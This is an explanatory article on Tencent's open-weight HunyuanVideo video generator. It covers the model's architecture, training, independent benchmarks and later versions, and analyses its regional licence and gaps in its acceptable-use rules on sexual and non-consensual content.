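# HunyuanVideo: Tencent's open-weight video generator, its licence and its misuse

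## The December 2024 release and how the model makes a video

HunyuanVideo is an AI model that turns a written description into a video clip of about five seconds. Tencent, the Chinese internet company that runs WeChat, published it on 3 December 2024. It has a little over 13 billion parameters, which Tencent said made it the largest publicly available model of its kind, according to The Decoder's *Tencent introduces open source video generator HunyuanVideo and challenges Sora*. Tencent also offered it as a service. TechNode reported a day after the launch that people could apply for a trial in Tencent's Yuanbao app and that business customers could use the model through Tencent Cloud. Several firms already sold access to video generators this way, but Tencent was unusual in letting people download its model.

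The download was mainly weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, with any prompt, and can alter it. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever the licence permits. Tencent's licence excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Tencent and most of the press called the release "open source", which is a little generous, since Tencent published the weights and the code for running them but not the training data.

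The strongest video generators at the time were closed. OpenAI had shown Sora in February 2024, and Runway's Gen-3, Kuaishou's Kling and Google's Veo followed. The public could use these models only through a website or a programming interface, if at all. Meta had described its Movie Gen in detail without releasing it. The open-weight models were smaller and weaker. CogVideoX, one of the better known, came in versions of 2 and 5 billion parameters. *HunyuanVideo* (Kong, Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the model's technical report, argued that this gap explained why outside research on video had lagged behind research on still images, where good open base models had attracted many people to experiment with them. Tencent had an obvious interest in making that argument, but *Open Video Gen Closes the Gap*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, described the earlier open models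 in much the same way. It also suggested that researchers who no longer had to pay for pretraining could put their effort into fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as a few dozen clips in one drawing style. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 13 billion weights, which takes a great deal of memory and produces a new file as large as the original.

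LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the cheap form, and most of what hobbyists do with a model like this depends on it. A neural network consists largely of matrices, big tables of weights. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and learns a correction to it, which it stores as the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

HunyuanVideo represents each piece of a clip as a list of 3,072 numbers, so a typical square matrix inside it measures 3072 by 3072 and holds 9.4 million weights. With a rank of 32, B measures 3072 by 32 and A measures 32 by 3072. Together they hold about 197,000 numbers, or 2% as many as the original matrix. BA can only express a fairly simple change to W, but that is often enough to teach a finished model one character, style or movement. The original weights stay as they were, so people can share the change as a small add-on file and load or remove it whenever they like.

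Tencent itself trained a LoRA for Hunyuan-Large, its large language model, so that the model would rewrite users' prompts into the form HunyuanVideo handles best.

### From prompt to clip

HunyuanVideo is a diffusion model, a type of model that generates an image or video by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Doing this directly on pixels would take a lot of computation. A clip of 129 frames at 720 by 1280, with three colour values per pixel, contains about 357 million numbers, and the model would have to process all of them at every step.

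The model therefore works on a compressed form of the video, called the latent. A separate network, the variational autoencoder (VAE), learns to compress video into latents and turn them back into video. Tencent's VAE shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and time by a factor of 4, and stores 16 values, or channels, at each remaining position. It compresses the first frame on its own and the other 128 in groups of four, which gives 1 + 32 = 33 latent frames. The resulting latent measures 33 by 90 by 160 with 16 channels, or 7.6 million numbers, about 47 times fewer than in the uncompressed clip. Because the VAE handles the first frame separately, it can also compress a still image as a one-frame video.

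Compressing along time was a fairly recent step. *Video Generation Models Explosion 2024* (2025), an overview by a researcher at NVIDIA, says that earlier systems such as Stable Video Diffusion encoded each frame separately with a VAE made for images, so they did not exploit the similarity between neighbouring frames. Compression loses some information, and Kong and colleagues measured the loss with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard score for how closely a copy matches its original. They reported 35.4 decibels on video for their VAE, compared with 33.2 for the one in CogVideoX-1.5, which shrinks video by the same factors.

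The VAE compresses video during training. When someone generates a clip from text, there is no video to compress, so the program fills a latent of the right shape with random noise. It then cuts the latent into patches that each cover one latent frame and two by two positions. This gives 33 × 45 × 80 = 118,800 patches. Each patch becomes a token, the unit a transformer network works on, and represents a square of 16 by 16 pixels over about four frames.

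The prompt goes through two text encoders. One is a language model trained on both pictures and text, which produces a vector for every token of the prompt. Kong and colleagues preferred it to T5, the text encoder common in earlier generators, saying that it represents words in a way closer to how images are represented. Because the language model processes text strictly left to right, they added a small network so that the vectors for earlier words can also reflect later ones. The other encoder is OpenAI's CLIP, which produces one summary vector for the whole prompt.

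People who downloaded the model had a slightly different setup. Tencent wrote in its user instructions, *Download Pretrained Models*, that it had not yet released its own language-model encoder, and it recommended a public substitute, llava-llama-3-8b.

The main network, a diffusion transformer, is a stack of 60 blocks. The first 20 are dual-stream blocks, in which video tokens and text tokens pass through separate sets of weights. *Video Generation Models Explosion 2024* explains that each of these blocks joins the two sequences for attention, in which every token draws information from other tokens, and then separates them again. Kong and colleagues write that the network processes the two independently at this stage, which isn't quite right. The remaining 40 are single-stream blocks, where text and video form one sequence and share weights.

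Attention in HunyuanVideo is "full", meaning that every token can draw on every other token, across the whole picture and the whole length of the clip. Older designs saved computation by attending within each frame first and then across time, but they have trouble with fast movement. If a person's head shifts between two frames, the patch that contains it in one frame has no direct link to the patch that contains it in the next, so the head may change shape. Full attention removes that problem but takes a lot of computation, since 118,800 tokens make about 14 billion pairs, and each block processes them 24 times in parallel with different weights.

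What this network predicts is a velocity. The training method, flow matching, takes a latent x₁ from the training data, draws random noise x₀ of the same shape, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and blends the two along a straight line:

xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

At t = 0 the blend is pure noise and at t = 1 it is the real latent. The velocity along the line is uₜ = x₁ − x₀, the change that would carry the noise all the way to the video. The network receives the blend, the time and the prompt, and outputs its own estimate vₜ. Training minimises the average squared error between the two:

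L = E ‖vₜ − uₜ‖²

Many different videos could produce the same noisy blend, so the best possible estimate of the velocity is an average over all of them. Following that average from pure noise in a single step would produce a blur. The model instead generates a video in small steps, 50 by default, and makes a new estimate of the velocity at each step.

The steps are unevenly spaced. Earlier research had observed that most of the change during generation happens in the first steps, so Tencent remaps the noise level n (1 at the start, 0 at the end) to sn / (1 + (s − 1)n), with s = 7 for 50 steps. Halfway through the run, where n would be 0.5, the remapped level is still 0.875, so the latent is nearly all noise for the first half of the steps. After the last step, the VAE's decoder turns the finished latent into frames.

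Diffusion models usually follow a prompt better if the program runs the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs. Tencent trained a copy of the model to produce the combined result in a single pass, which made generation about 1.9 times faster.

The model was still slow. It takes 1,904 seconds, or just under 32 minutes, to make one clip at full resolution on a single graphics processor, and 338 seconds on eight. These figures come from Tencent's model card, the page that accompanies the download, which is also titled *HunyuanVideo* (2024). The model needs up to 60 gigabytes of graphics memory, while the largest consumer cards at the time had 24. Few people could therefore run it at home as Tencent supplied it, although anybody could download the weights in December 2024.

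### Training

Tencent trained the model on still images first, because captioned images far outnumber captioned videos and because a network already trained on images learns motion sooner. The first stage used billions of image and text pairs at 256 pixels. The second added 512-pixel images but kept the 256-pixel size, after Kong and colleagues found that training on 512 alone badly damaged the model's results at 256.

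Tencent then trained the model on video, starting with short clips at low resolution, then longer ones, then long clips at high resolution, ending at 129 frames of 720 by 1280 pixels. It kept images in the training data throughout so that the model would not forget what it had learned from them.

Tencent ran the video data through automatic filters, which it tightened from stage to stage. The filters removed blurred clips, clips with little movement and clips with too much on-screen text, and detected watermarks and logos. The published list has no filter for sexual material. A captioning model then described every clip under fixed headings such as background, style, lighting and type of shot, and a classifier labelled 14 kinds of camera movement. Kong and colleagues did not name the sources of the videos, but wrote that the principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation governed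 the collection.

In the last stage of training, Tencent fine-tuned the model on about one million clips picked by human annotators. They judged each clip on its look (colour, lighting and the placement of objects) and its motion, including whether an action ran to completion.

Tencent chose the model's size of 13 billion parameters partly from experiments, and also weighed the cost of running it. It trained seven smaller models, from 92 million to 6.6 billion parameters, and fitted curves for the best model size and amount of data at a given computing budget. For video, the best size grew with the budget to the power 0.36 and the best amount of data to the power 0.63, so the data should grow faster than the model as the budget increases. Solving the curves for 13 billion parameters gives an optimum of roughly 740 billion tokens for the first image stage and 920 billion for the first video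 stage, but Tencent did not publish the amounts it used.

### How good it was

Tencent compared HunyuanVideo with five closed rivals on 1,533 prompts. It generated one clip per prompt, with no second tries, left the rivals on their default settings, and had 60 professional evaluators judge the results. Kong and colleagues reported these scores:

| Model | Text alignment | Motion quality | Visual quality | Overall |
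|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo | 61.8% | 66.5% | 95.7% | 41.3% |
| Chinese model A | 62.6% | 61.7% | 95.6% | 37.7% |
| Chinese model B | 60.1% | 62.9% | 97.7% | 37.5% |
| Runway Gen-3 | 47.7% | 54.7% | 97.5% | 27.4% |
| Luma 1.6 | 57.6% | 44.2% | 94.1% | 24.8% |
| Chinese model C | 48.4% | 47.2% | 96.3% | 24.6% |

HunyuanVideo's lead came from motion. It ranked fourth of the six on visual quality, behind Gen-3, and a narrow second on following the prompt. Kong and colleagues don't define the overall score, but for every model it is slightly higher than the product of the other three scores, which is about right if a clip had to pass on all three. If so, visual quality hardly affected the ranking, because nearly every clip from every model passed on it.

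The margin over Gen-3 is large, but the margin over the runner-up is 3.6 points. That is roughly two standard errors if each clip counts once, so the difference is probably real but too uncertain to support a strong conclusion. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because Tencent did not name the three Chinese models. The comparison also omits Sora, which OpenAI released to the public only some days after HunyuanVideo came out.

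Tencent states on the *HunyuanVideo* model card that the evaluators judged a "high-quality version" of the model, different from the fast version it had released. The 41.3% figure is therefore for a version that the public did not have in December 2024.

Independent results began to appear in March 2025. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VBench-2.0*, scored HunyuanVideo, Sora, Kling 1.6 and CogVideoX-1.5 on 18 abilities, using automatic judges that they had checked against human preferences. HunyuanVideo came first on two of the 18. It scored 88.6% on human anatomy, against 87.0% for Kling and 59.7% for CogVideoX-1.5, and it also led on moving an object to a stated place, which all four models did badly. It was the worst of the four at keeping a person's clothes the same through a clip. On camera movement it scored 34% to Kling's 62%, despite the 14 kinds of camera-movement label in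 its training captions. By these scores, its strength with human subjects is mostly in anatomy, though Zheng and colleagues credit it with impressive strength on human subjects in general. They guess, reasonably, that its training data was rich in good footage of people.

In the same month, Bansal, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked human raters in *VideoPhy-2* whether clips of sports and everyday actions matched the prompt and obeyed ordinary physics. Only 17.2% of HunyuanVideo's clips did both, compared with 23.3% for Sora, though on only 60 clips, and 25.0% for the smaller CogVideoX-5B. Wan2.1, an open-weight model that Alibaba had released in February, scored highest of the four at 32.6%.

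The comparison was slightly uneven because Bansal and colleagues gave most models detailed prompts averaging 138 words, but gave HunyuanVideo the original prompts of about 16 words, since CLIP accepts only 77 tokens. The longer prompts might well have worked, because CLIP supplies only the summary vector in this model and the language model is the main text encoder. They might not have improved the results, though. In *PhyWorldBench* (2025), a similar test from July with 1,050 clips per model, raters passed 15.9% of HunyuanVideo's clips from plain prompts and 15.5% from richly detailed ones. Only prompts that spelled out the physical consequences raised the figure, to 19.8%.

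That test also included both Western rivals from Tencent's own comparison, Gen-3 and Luma. HunyuanVideo passed on 18.5% of clips overall and Gen-3 on 13.0%, so its lead over Gen-3 held up with raters whom Tencent had not chosen. Luma nearly matched it at 18.4%, though perhaps in a newer version than the one Tencent had tested. Kling 1.6 scored about the same, at 18.8%, while Sora scored 20.8% and Pika 2.0, another closed model, came first with 26.2%. On physical realism, at least, a model that anyone could download was comparable to several closed ones, though some way behind the best.

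## Later versions and what others built: image-to-video, Avatar and HunyuanVideo 1.5

The first HunyuanVideo worked only from text, and at full resolution it needed more than twice the memory of the largest consumer graphics card. During 2025 Tencent published versions that start from a picture or a sound recording, and in November it published HunyuanVideo 1.5, a smaller model for home computers. Meanwhile, outside researchers worked on making the model faster, and Tencent built one of their methods into version 1.5.

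### Image-to-video

Tencent released HunyuanVideo-I2V, the image-to-video version, on 6 March 2025. The user supplies a still picture and a prompt, and the model makes a clip of up to 129 frames that starts from the picture. According to Tencent's model card, *HunyuanVideo-I2V* (2025), the first release had a bug that changed the identity of the person in the picture, and Tencent released corrected weights the next day.

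The conversion needed only modest changes to the network. The program compresses the picture as a one-frame video, puts the resulting latent in the first frame's place, and fills the other 32 latent frames with noise as usual. It sets the first frame's timestep to 0, the value for a finished latent, so the network treats that frame as already clean and can use it at every step to denoise the others.

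The language model that encodes the prompt can process images as well as text, so it also receives the picture. It produces tokens representing what the picture contains, which join the video tokens for attention. The VAE latent carries the picture's exact appearance, while the language model's tokens help the network connect the picture with the prompt.

Kong and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on two million portrait videos to improve human movement and overall look. They removed videos with more than five people or with small main subjects, and checked the rest by hand. They unfroze the network's layers gradually so that it would keep most of its ability with landscapes, animals and plants. The portrait version can also take both a first and a last frame and fill in the movement between them. Kong and colleagues show sample frames but no scores, so it's hard to say how much the extra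 training helped.

For steadier clips, Tencent recommends the same shift as before, s = 7, with a "stability" option on. For more movement, it recommends s = 17 with the option off. At s = 17 the noise level is still 0.94 halfway through the run, so even more of the steps go to the early stage.

Tencent also published code for training LoRAs that add special effects. One example makes a person's hair grow rapidly, and another makes two people in a picture move together and hug. The training captions include a trigger phrase, which the LoRA learns to associate with the effect. Training with Tencent's script took 79 gigabytes of graphics memory even at 360p, although the finished LoRA also worked at 720p. The model will animate a photograph of anyone, including someone who never agreed to it.

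### Talking figures

Tencent built more specialised models on the same base. It released HunyuanCustom, for customised video, on 8 May 2025, and on 6 June added versions that also take sound or an existing video as input, according to Tencent's *HunyuanCustom* (2025). HunyuanVideo-Avatar, also from May, turns a picture of a character and a sound recording into a clip of the character speaking or singing along.

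Chen, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *HunyuanVideo-Avatar*, start from the image-to-video model but feed in the reference picture differently. A model that has to reproduce a reference picture tends to copy its pose and expression, which makes the figure stiff. To avoid this, they repeat the picture's latent over the length of the clip, pass it through a few extra layers and add it to the noisy video latent. They also append the picture's tokens to the sequence, at a time position just before the first frame, and shift their spatial position so that the network doesn't just paste the picture into the clip.

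Chen and colleagues compared their method with two alternatives. It scored 4.13 for variety of movement, against 2.34 for a version that attached the repeated picture as extra channels. But it scored lowest of the three for lip synchronisation and for preserving the character's identity, where it got 4.28 and the extra-channel version got 4.58. Chen and colleagues describe their method as better on both movement and consistency, though based on these scores it appears to lose some likeness in exchange for much more movement.

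The sound goes through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, which supplies ten tokens for each video frame. Since the VAE compresses frames in groups of four, the program groups the sound in the same way, giving 40 sound tokens per latent frame. Each latent frame then draws information only from the sound at its own moment:

y″ = y′ + α · CrossAttn(g, y′) · M

Here y′ is the video representation, g the sound, α a weight that sets the effect's strength, and M a mask that is zero outside a box around the character's face. Without the mask, one recording moves the lips of everybody in the picture. Giving each face its own mask makes conversations possible, because each character can follow a different recording.

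The model takes facial emotion from an additional input, a reference picture with the desired expression, rather than from the recording. Chen and colleagues fed this picture into the dual-stream blocks after finding that the single-stream blocks did not learn from it. Each picture supplies only one emotion, so the model can get the expression wrong when a speech turns from cheerful to angry.

Recordings are often longer than the 129 frames the base model can make, so the program handles them in segments. It moves the segment boundaries a little at every denoising step so that the seams don't build up in one place. This adds no computation, but the model was already slow, taking about 60 minutes to make a ten-second clip at 720 by 1216 pixels.

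Chen and colleagues trained Avatar on 500,000 clips with speech or other character sound, about 1,250 hours in total. It did well in their tests, but less clearly than they suggest. In their table, an earlier system, Sonic, has better synchronisation scores on both sets of portrait videos, 5.58 to 4.92 and 5.81 to 5.30, although they claim the best scores for Avatar. Avatar did lead on synchronisation on their own set of 250 full-body videos, where it scored 5.56 and ByteDance's closed OmniHuman-1 scored 5.34.

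Chen and colleagues also asked 30 people to rate full-body clips from 1 to 5. Avatar scored 0.05 points higher than OmniHuman-1 on identity and 0.04 higher on lip synchronisation, differences too small to mean much with 30 raters. OmniHuman-1 led by 0.20 on natural faces and 0.30 on natural bodies. They attributed this lead partly to the upscaling in OmniHuman's online service and partly to flaws that Avatar inherited from HunyuanVideo. Avatar scored higher than the other two systems, Hallo3 and FantasyTalking, on all four questions.

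### Sliding Tile Attention

Tencent had argued that a strong open model would encourage outside research, and attention was an obvious early target. In *Fast Video Generation with Sliding Tile Attention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) timed HunyuanVideo on an H100, a data-centre processor. A five-second clip took 945 seconds to generate even with a fast implementation of full attention, and attention accounted for 800 of those seconds.

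Researchers could examine the model's attention computation because they had its weights, and they found that most of this computation contributed little. On average, a local window containing 15.5% of the tokens received 70% of the attention. The 24 parallel attention operations in each block, called "heads", differed in how far they reached, but each head behaved much the same from one prompt to another.

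Earlier methods that let each token attend only to a window around itself ended up slower, because graphics processors compute attention in blocks of tokens. If the window moves one token at a time, its edge cuts through many blocks, and the processor computes those blocks in full before discarding part of the result. Two such methods took 1,858 and 2,567 seconds on the same task.

Zhang and colleagues instead group tokens into small cubes, called tiles, that match the processor's blocks. All tokens in a tile share one window, which moves one whole tile at a time, so the processor either computes a block completely or skips it. They choose each head's window without retraining by trying the smallest first and accepting it if the model's output stays close enough to the original.

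This cut the time to 695 seconds (685 in the abstract). Human judges compared the results with the original model's on 200 prompts. They called 74.5% of the pairs ties and preferred the original slightly more often in the rest. Much smaller windows and eight hours of fine-tuning on eight processors cut the time to 268 seconds. The evidence on quality is weaker for this faster version. The automatic VBench score fell only from 82.71% to 82.62%, but Zhang and colleagues say such metrics are often unreliable, and their human judges saw a slower version.

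### HunyuanVideo 1.5

Tencent released HunyuanVideo 1.5 on 20 November 2025, under another licence of its own. The model has 8.3 billion parameters and makes clips of five to ten seconds from text or a picture. Its network has 54 dual-stream blocks and represents each token as 2,048 numbers, compared with 60 blocks and 3,072 numbers in the first model. *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (Wu, Zou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the design.

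The new VAE shrinks height and width by a factor of 16 instead of 8, but the transformer doesn't have fewer tokens to process, because each token still covers 16 by 16 pixels. The first model grouped latent positions two by two to form each token. Version 1.5 makes each latent position its own token, as shown by the patch size of 1 in Hugging Face's *HunyuanVideo15Transformer3DModel*, the documentation for the network in Diffusers, a widely used software library.

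Wu and colleagues attribute the model's speed partly to high compression, which keeps the token count low, but that can't explain an advantage over the first HunyuanVideo. The smaller network can explain one, because the computation for full attention grows with the number and width of the network's blocks. For the same number of tokens, full attention takes about 60% as much computation as in the first model.

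Tencent also changed how the model handles its inputs. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, encodes the prompt, and a second encoder handles written characters so that signs and captions in a clip are legible. The program now attaches the starting picture's latent to the noisy video latent as extra channels, instead of replacing the first latent frame with it, and adds features from a separate image encoder.

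The training data grew to about 800 million clips, which Tencent cut from more than 10 million hours of raw video. The published list of video filters again includes no filter for sexual material. After pretraining, Tencent tuned the text-to-video and image-to-video models separately with human feedback. For text-to-video, people first compared pairs of clips, because automatic reward models could not reliably score fine differences in movement.

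#### Skipping parts of the attention

For long clips Wu and colleagues combined the local windows of Sliding Tile Attention with a selection that depends on the content. The program divides the tokens into blocks and makes an averaged summary of each. It then scores every block by how well it matches what the current block is looking for, minus a penalty for resembling many other blocks:

importance = λ · similarity − β · redundancy

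The current block attends only to high-scoring blocks that also lie within its local window.

Tencent advertises a speed-up of 1.87 times from sparse attention for ten-second clips at 720p. The time per step fell from 5.51 to 2.95 seconds on eight data-centre processors with no other optimisation. For five-second clips, the speed-up was 1.28 times. With Tencent's other accelerations switched on, the gains fell to 1.66 times for ten-second clips and 1.07 times for five-second clips. Tencent's *HunyuanVideo-1.5* (2025), the model's user guide, also limits sparse attention to NVIDIA's H-series data-centre processors, so people with home graphics cards don't benefit from it.

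#### Memory and upscaling

Home users gain more from the lower memory requirement. Wu and colleagues report a peak of 13.6 gigabytes for a 121-frame clip at 720p, which fits on a consumer card such as the RTX 4090. The *HunyuanVideo* model card lists 60 gigabytes for 129 frames at that resolution and 45 gigabytes at 544 by 960. The compressed weights Tencent released two weeks after the first launch saved only about 10 gigabytes.

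The comparison somewhat overstates the new model's advantage. Tencent measured the 13.6 gigabytes with offloading, which keeps parts of the model in the computer's ordinary memory until the graphics card needs them, and with a VAE that decodes the clip in pieces. At the usual two bytes per weight, the model's 8.3 billion weights take up 16.6 gigabytes, too much to fit into 13.6 at once. The first model's weights take about 26 gigabytes on the same basis. The smaller network therefore saves roughly 9 gigabytes, and much of the remaining difference probably comes from memory management, which slows generation.

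A separate network can enlarge the finished clip to 1080p. It has the same design and size as the main one but needs only six to eight steps, because it starts from a low-resolution version of the clip instead of noise alone. On 5 December 2025 Tencent released a 480p image-to-video model that makes a clip in 8 or 12 steps instead of 50.

#### Community tools

Most hobbyists don't run Tencent's own code. Many use ComfyUI, which supports version 1.5 and lets users connect the stages of generation as boxes on a screen. A developer known as Kijai had HunyuanCustom working in a ComfyUI extension just five days after its release. Tencent also recommends Wan2GP, a community program that runs version 1.5 with as little as 6 gigabytes of graphics memory, a tenth of the figure for the first model. Hobbyists use add-on files called LoRAs for speed as well as for characters and styles, and Wan2GP supports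 LoRAs that reduce generation to eight steps.

### How version 1.5 compares with its rivals

Tencent compared version 1.5 with Alibaba's open-weight Wan 2.2 and three closed models, using 300 text prompts and 300 pictures. More than 100 professional assessors saw clips from two models at a time and chose the better clip, or rated the two equally good or equally bad. Each model ran once per prompt.

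| Task and rival | 1.5 better | Rival better | Equally bad | Equally good | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: Wan 2.2 | 34.9% | 17.8% | 40.7% | 6.6% | +17.1 |
| Text: Kling 2.1 Master | 31.6% | 19.0% | 42.8% | 6.8% | +12.6 |
| Text: Seedance Pro | 31.7% | 20.7% | 38.6% | 9.1% | +11.0 |
| Text: Veo 3 | 24.6% | 35.0% | 30.7% | 9.7% | −10.3 |
| Picture: Wan 2.2 | 45.6% | 33.0% | 18.6% | 2.9% | +12.7 |
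| Picture: Kling 2.1 Master | 40.6% | 30.9% | 22.7% | 5.8% | +9.7 |
| Picture: Seedance Pro | 30.6% | 36.4% | 26.6% | 6.4% | −5.8 |
| Picture: Veo 3 | 37.4% | 41.1% | 18.4% | 3.1% | −3.6 |

The last column, which Wu and colleagues misleadingly call the "win rate", is the share of wins minus the share of losses, in percentage points. Version 1.5 won 34.9% of its text-to-video comparisons with Wan 2.2, or about two thirds of those with a winner. The assessors thought both clips were bad in 40.7% of the pairs.

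If each prompt counts as one judgement, HunyuanVideo 1.5's lead over Wan 2.2 in text-to-video is about four standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. It trails Google's Veo 3 by a little over two standard errors in text-to-video but by less than one in image-to-video, where the two models may well be equal.

Separate ratings suggest where the text-to-video results came from. Version 1.5 had the best score of the five for structural stability, meaning that bodies and objects keep their shape. It also followed instructions far better than Wan 2.2, scoring 61.6 against 44.1. It came third on motion, which had given the first HunyuanVideo its lead in Tencent's tests, and last on aesthetic quality.

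These results are good evidence that version 1.5 was better than Wan 2.2 in November 2025, despite being much smaller. Wan 2.2 has 27 billion parameters and uses 14 billion at a time. Wu and colleagues also claim a new state of the art among open models, but Wan 2.2 was the only open rival they tested. They name Kling 2.5, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 as the leading closed systems, but compared their model with the older Kling 2.1 and Veo 3. The tests are now a year old, so they don't show where the family ranks among open video models in late 2026.

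## The licence that excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea

Anyone could download HunyuanVideo, but Tencent did not give everyone permission to use it. Tencent released the model under the Tencent Hunyuan Community License Agreement, according to the notice that accompanies the weights (Tencent, 2024). It reprinted the full text of the licence, dated 3 December 2024, with its later model HunyuanCustom (Tencent, 2025).

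### What Tencent permits

The agreement opens with a warning in capitals that it does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. It then defines its "Territory" as the whole world except those three places. Inside the Territory, anyone may use, copy, alter and share the model for free, including for business. People who pass it on may do so only within the Territory, and must include the licence, mark any files they have changed and add a short copyright notice. Tencent also encourages them to publish a blog post about their experience.

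Clause 5(c) bans everyone from using, copying, altering, distributing or displaying the model or the clips it generates outside the Territory. *Open Video Gen Closes the Gap* summarised the licence as permission for developers who live outside the EU, the UK and South Korea, but the clause restricts where people use the model, regardless of where they live. A German visiting Japan could use it there, while an American living in Berlin could not use it at home.

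Companies with more than 100 million monthly active users need separate permission, which Tencent can refuse at its discretion. The count includes users of all a company's products, even those unrelated to video. Tencent counts users in the month before the model's release, so on a literal reading, a start-up that passes 100 million later can keep using that version without separate permission.

Clause 5(b) bans using the model or its clips to improve any other AI model, except Hunyuan models and their "Model Derivatives". That term covers altered versions, which would include a LoRA, and any separate model trained on Hunyuan's outputs to perform similarly. A developer may therefore train a small imitation of HunyuanVideo, and the imitation then falls under the same licence. Using the same clips to improve an unrelated video generator is a breach. The two uses could be hard to tell apart,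 since any model that learns from HunyuanVideo's clips will become a bit more like HunyuanVideo.

Users own the derivatives they make, subject to Tencent's rights in the original. Tencent claims no rights in the clips users generate and makes users solely responsible for them. If a third party sues over someone's use of the model, that user must cover Tencent's losses. A user who sues anyone claiming that the model or its output infringes the user's rights loses the licence on the day they file. Tencent can also end the licence for any breach, after which the user must delete the model. Hong Kong law governs the agreement, and only Hong Kong courts can hear disputes about it.

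### The acceptable-use list

The licence lists 20 banned uses. The first is any use outside the Territory, and the others include breaking the law, exploiting minors, harassment, election disinformation and military purposes. Anyone who publishes a clip must state conspicuously that a machine made it.

The list never mentions pornography, nudity or sexual content involving adults. A sexual clip of an invented adult breaks no specific rule, provided it is legal and labelled. Tencent might object under item 15, which bans uses that violate or disrespect "the social ethics and moral standards of other countries or regions". Those standards differ so much between countries that it's hard to know what the item rules out.

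The licence is less clear about sexual clips of real people. Item 13 bans impersonating someone without consent, authorisation or legal right, and the rules on harassment, harm and illegal use may also apply. But impersonation usually means passing oneself off as someone else, so it is debatable whether a clip impersonates the person shown if its maker labels it as AI-generated, as Tencent requires. Tencent could have removed the doubt by banning sexual images of real people made without their consent.

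Tencent does not appear to have written the list with video in mind. It last modified the list on 5 November 2024, four weeks before HunyuanVideo came out, and the list's examples of generated content are images, code, posts and articles.

### Why it is not open source

The usual standard for open-source software is the Open Source Definition, which the non-profit Open Source Initiative maintains. It bars licences from discriminating against people, groups or fields of endeavour. Tencent's licence withholds permission from everyone in 29 countries and from the largest companies, and it rules out military use and most training of other models.

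ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of software licences, classifies the matching licence for Tencent's image generator, Hunyuan Image 3.0, as "source-available", meaning that the material is available, but only on restrictive terms. That label suits HunyuanVideo too. Tencent withheld the training data, and the European Open Source AI Index, in its entry on *HunyuanVideo*, found none for version 1.5 either.

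Tencent's notice for HunyuanVideo lists modified code from several projects under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that is more generous than Tencent's own and grants permanent, worldwide permission. A developer in the EU can use those components freely, but Tencent's licence doesn't permit them to use the model built with that code.

### A user in Germany

Clause 5(c) forbids someone in Germany from downloading the weights, making a clip with them or posting it on YouTube, because that would mean copying the model, running it or displaying its output outside the Territory.

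Tencent's legal options are much less clear. Under the agreement, using the model counts as accepting the terms, but the agreement also states that it does not apply in the EU. If it doesn't apply, clause 5(c) does not bind the German user as a contract, and Tencent would have to rely on copyright or another right in the weights that exists without an agreement. It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, because a training program produces the numbers and copyright normally protects human authorship. If the agreement does apply despite its opening words, Tencent has a claim for breach of contract, which it would have to bring in Hong Kong.

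Tencent would have an even weaker case over the clip. It claims no rights in outputs, so it can hardly demand the clip's removal as the owner. It would have to rely on the licence as a contract, which a viewer who shares the clip has never accepted.

The ban on display also affects people who have permission to use the model. A user in Canada may make a clip, but once it is on YouTube, people in Germany can watch it. The licence does not make clear whether a clip is displayed only where the user uploads it, in which case the Canadian is safe, or wherever people watch it. The second reading would make almost every public post a breach. Tencent can't have wanted that, given that it encourages users to publicise their work with the model.

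In *Hunyuan License?*, a post on the forum of the video tool ComfyUI, Arunderan asked whether an EU resident could publish clips made with the model or use them commercially. Arunderan had also heard a rumour that someone who makes videos about AI had taken one down because of the licence. Even if the rumour is true, it doesn't show that Tencent asked for the removal or enforced the clause against anyone.

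### Why these three places

The licence gives no reason for the exclusion. The usual explanations are guesses based on laws that were in force or pending at the time, and none fits all three places well.

The most obvious possible reason for excluding the EU is its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, four months before the model's release. WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) explains that the Act treats general-purpose AI models as a separate category with its own duties. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. They include publishing a summary of training data, which would be awkward for Tencent because it had not named the sources of its videos.

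Giving the model away would not have exempted it from the Act. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) lists uploading a model to a public repository, for download in the EU, as an example of when the rules apply. The Act has an exception for open-source AI systems, but Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls it "surprisingly limited", and Tencent's licence is not open source. Because the licence excluded the EU, Tencent could at least argue that it had never offered the model there.

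HunyuanVideo may not count as a general-purpose model. The definition, quoted in Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025), requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, and HunyuanVideo only makes video. The European Commission did not publish guidance on this until July 2025. Because of that uncertainty, a cautious lawyer in December 2024 might have advised staying out of the EU.

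The AI Act is a plausible reason for excluding the EU, but it can't directly explain the exclusion of the UK and South Korea. South Korea's parliament passed its own AI law, the AI Basic Act, on 26 December 2024, 23 days after HunyuanVideo's release, and the law took effect in January 2026. Tencent may have expected the law. Tencent Cloud's terms for AI services list both the EU AI Act and the South Korean law as examples of laws that customers must obey. Tencent's lawyers evidently came to consider the two laws together, though the terms are undated and cover services that Tencent sells, not models that it gives away.

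The United Kingdom's exclusion is the hardest to explain, because the country had left the EU and had no general AI law in December 2024. Tencent might have expected it to pass one, or might have grouped it with the EU out of habit.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU, and South Korea has a comparable law. But if data protection had been the main reason for the exclusions, one would expect Tencent to have also excluded Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which apply the GDPR too. Its licence permits use in all three. Tencent says it collected its data on GDPR principles, but this doesn't rule out data protection as the reason, since making such a statement is easier than defending it to a regulator.

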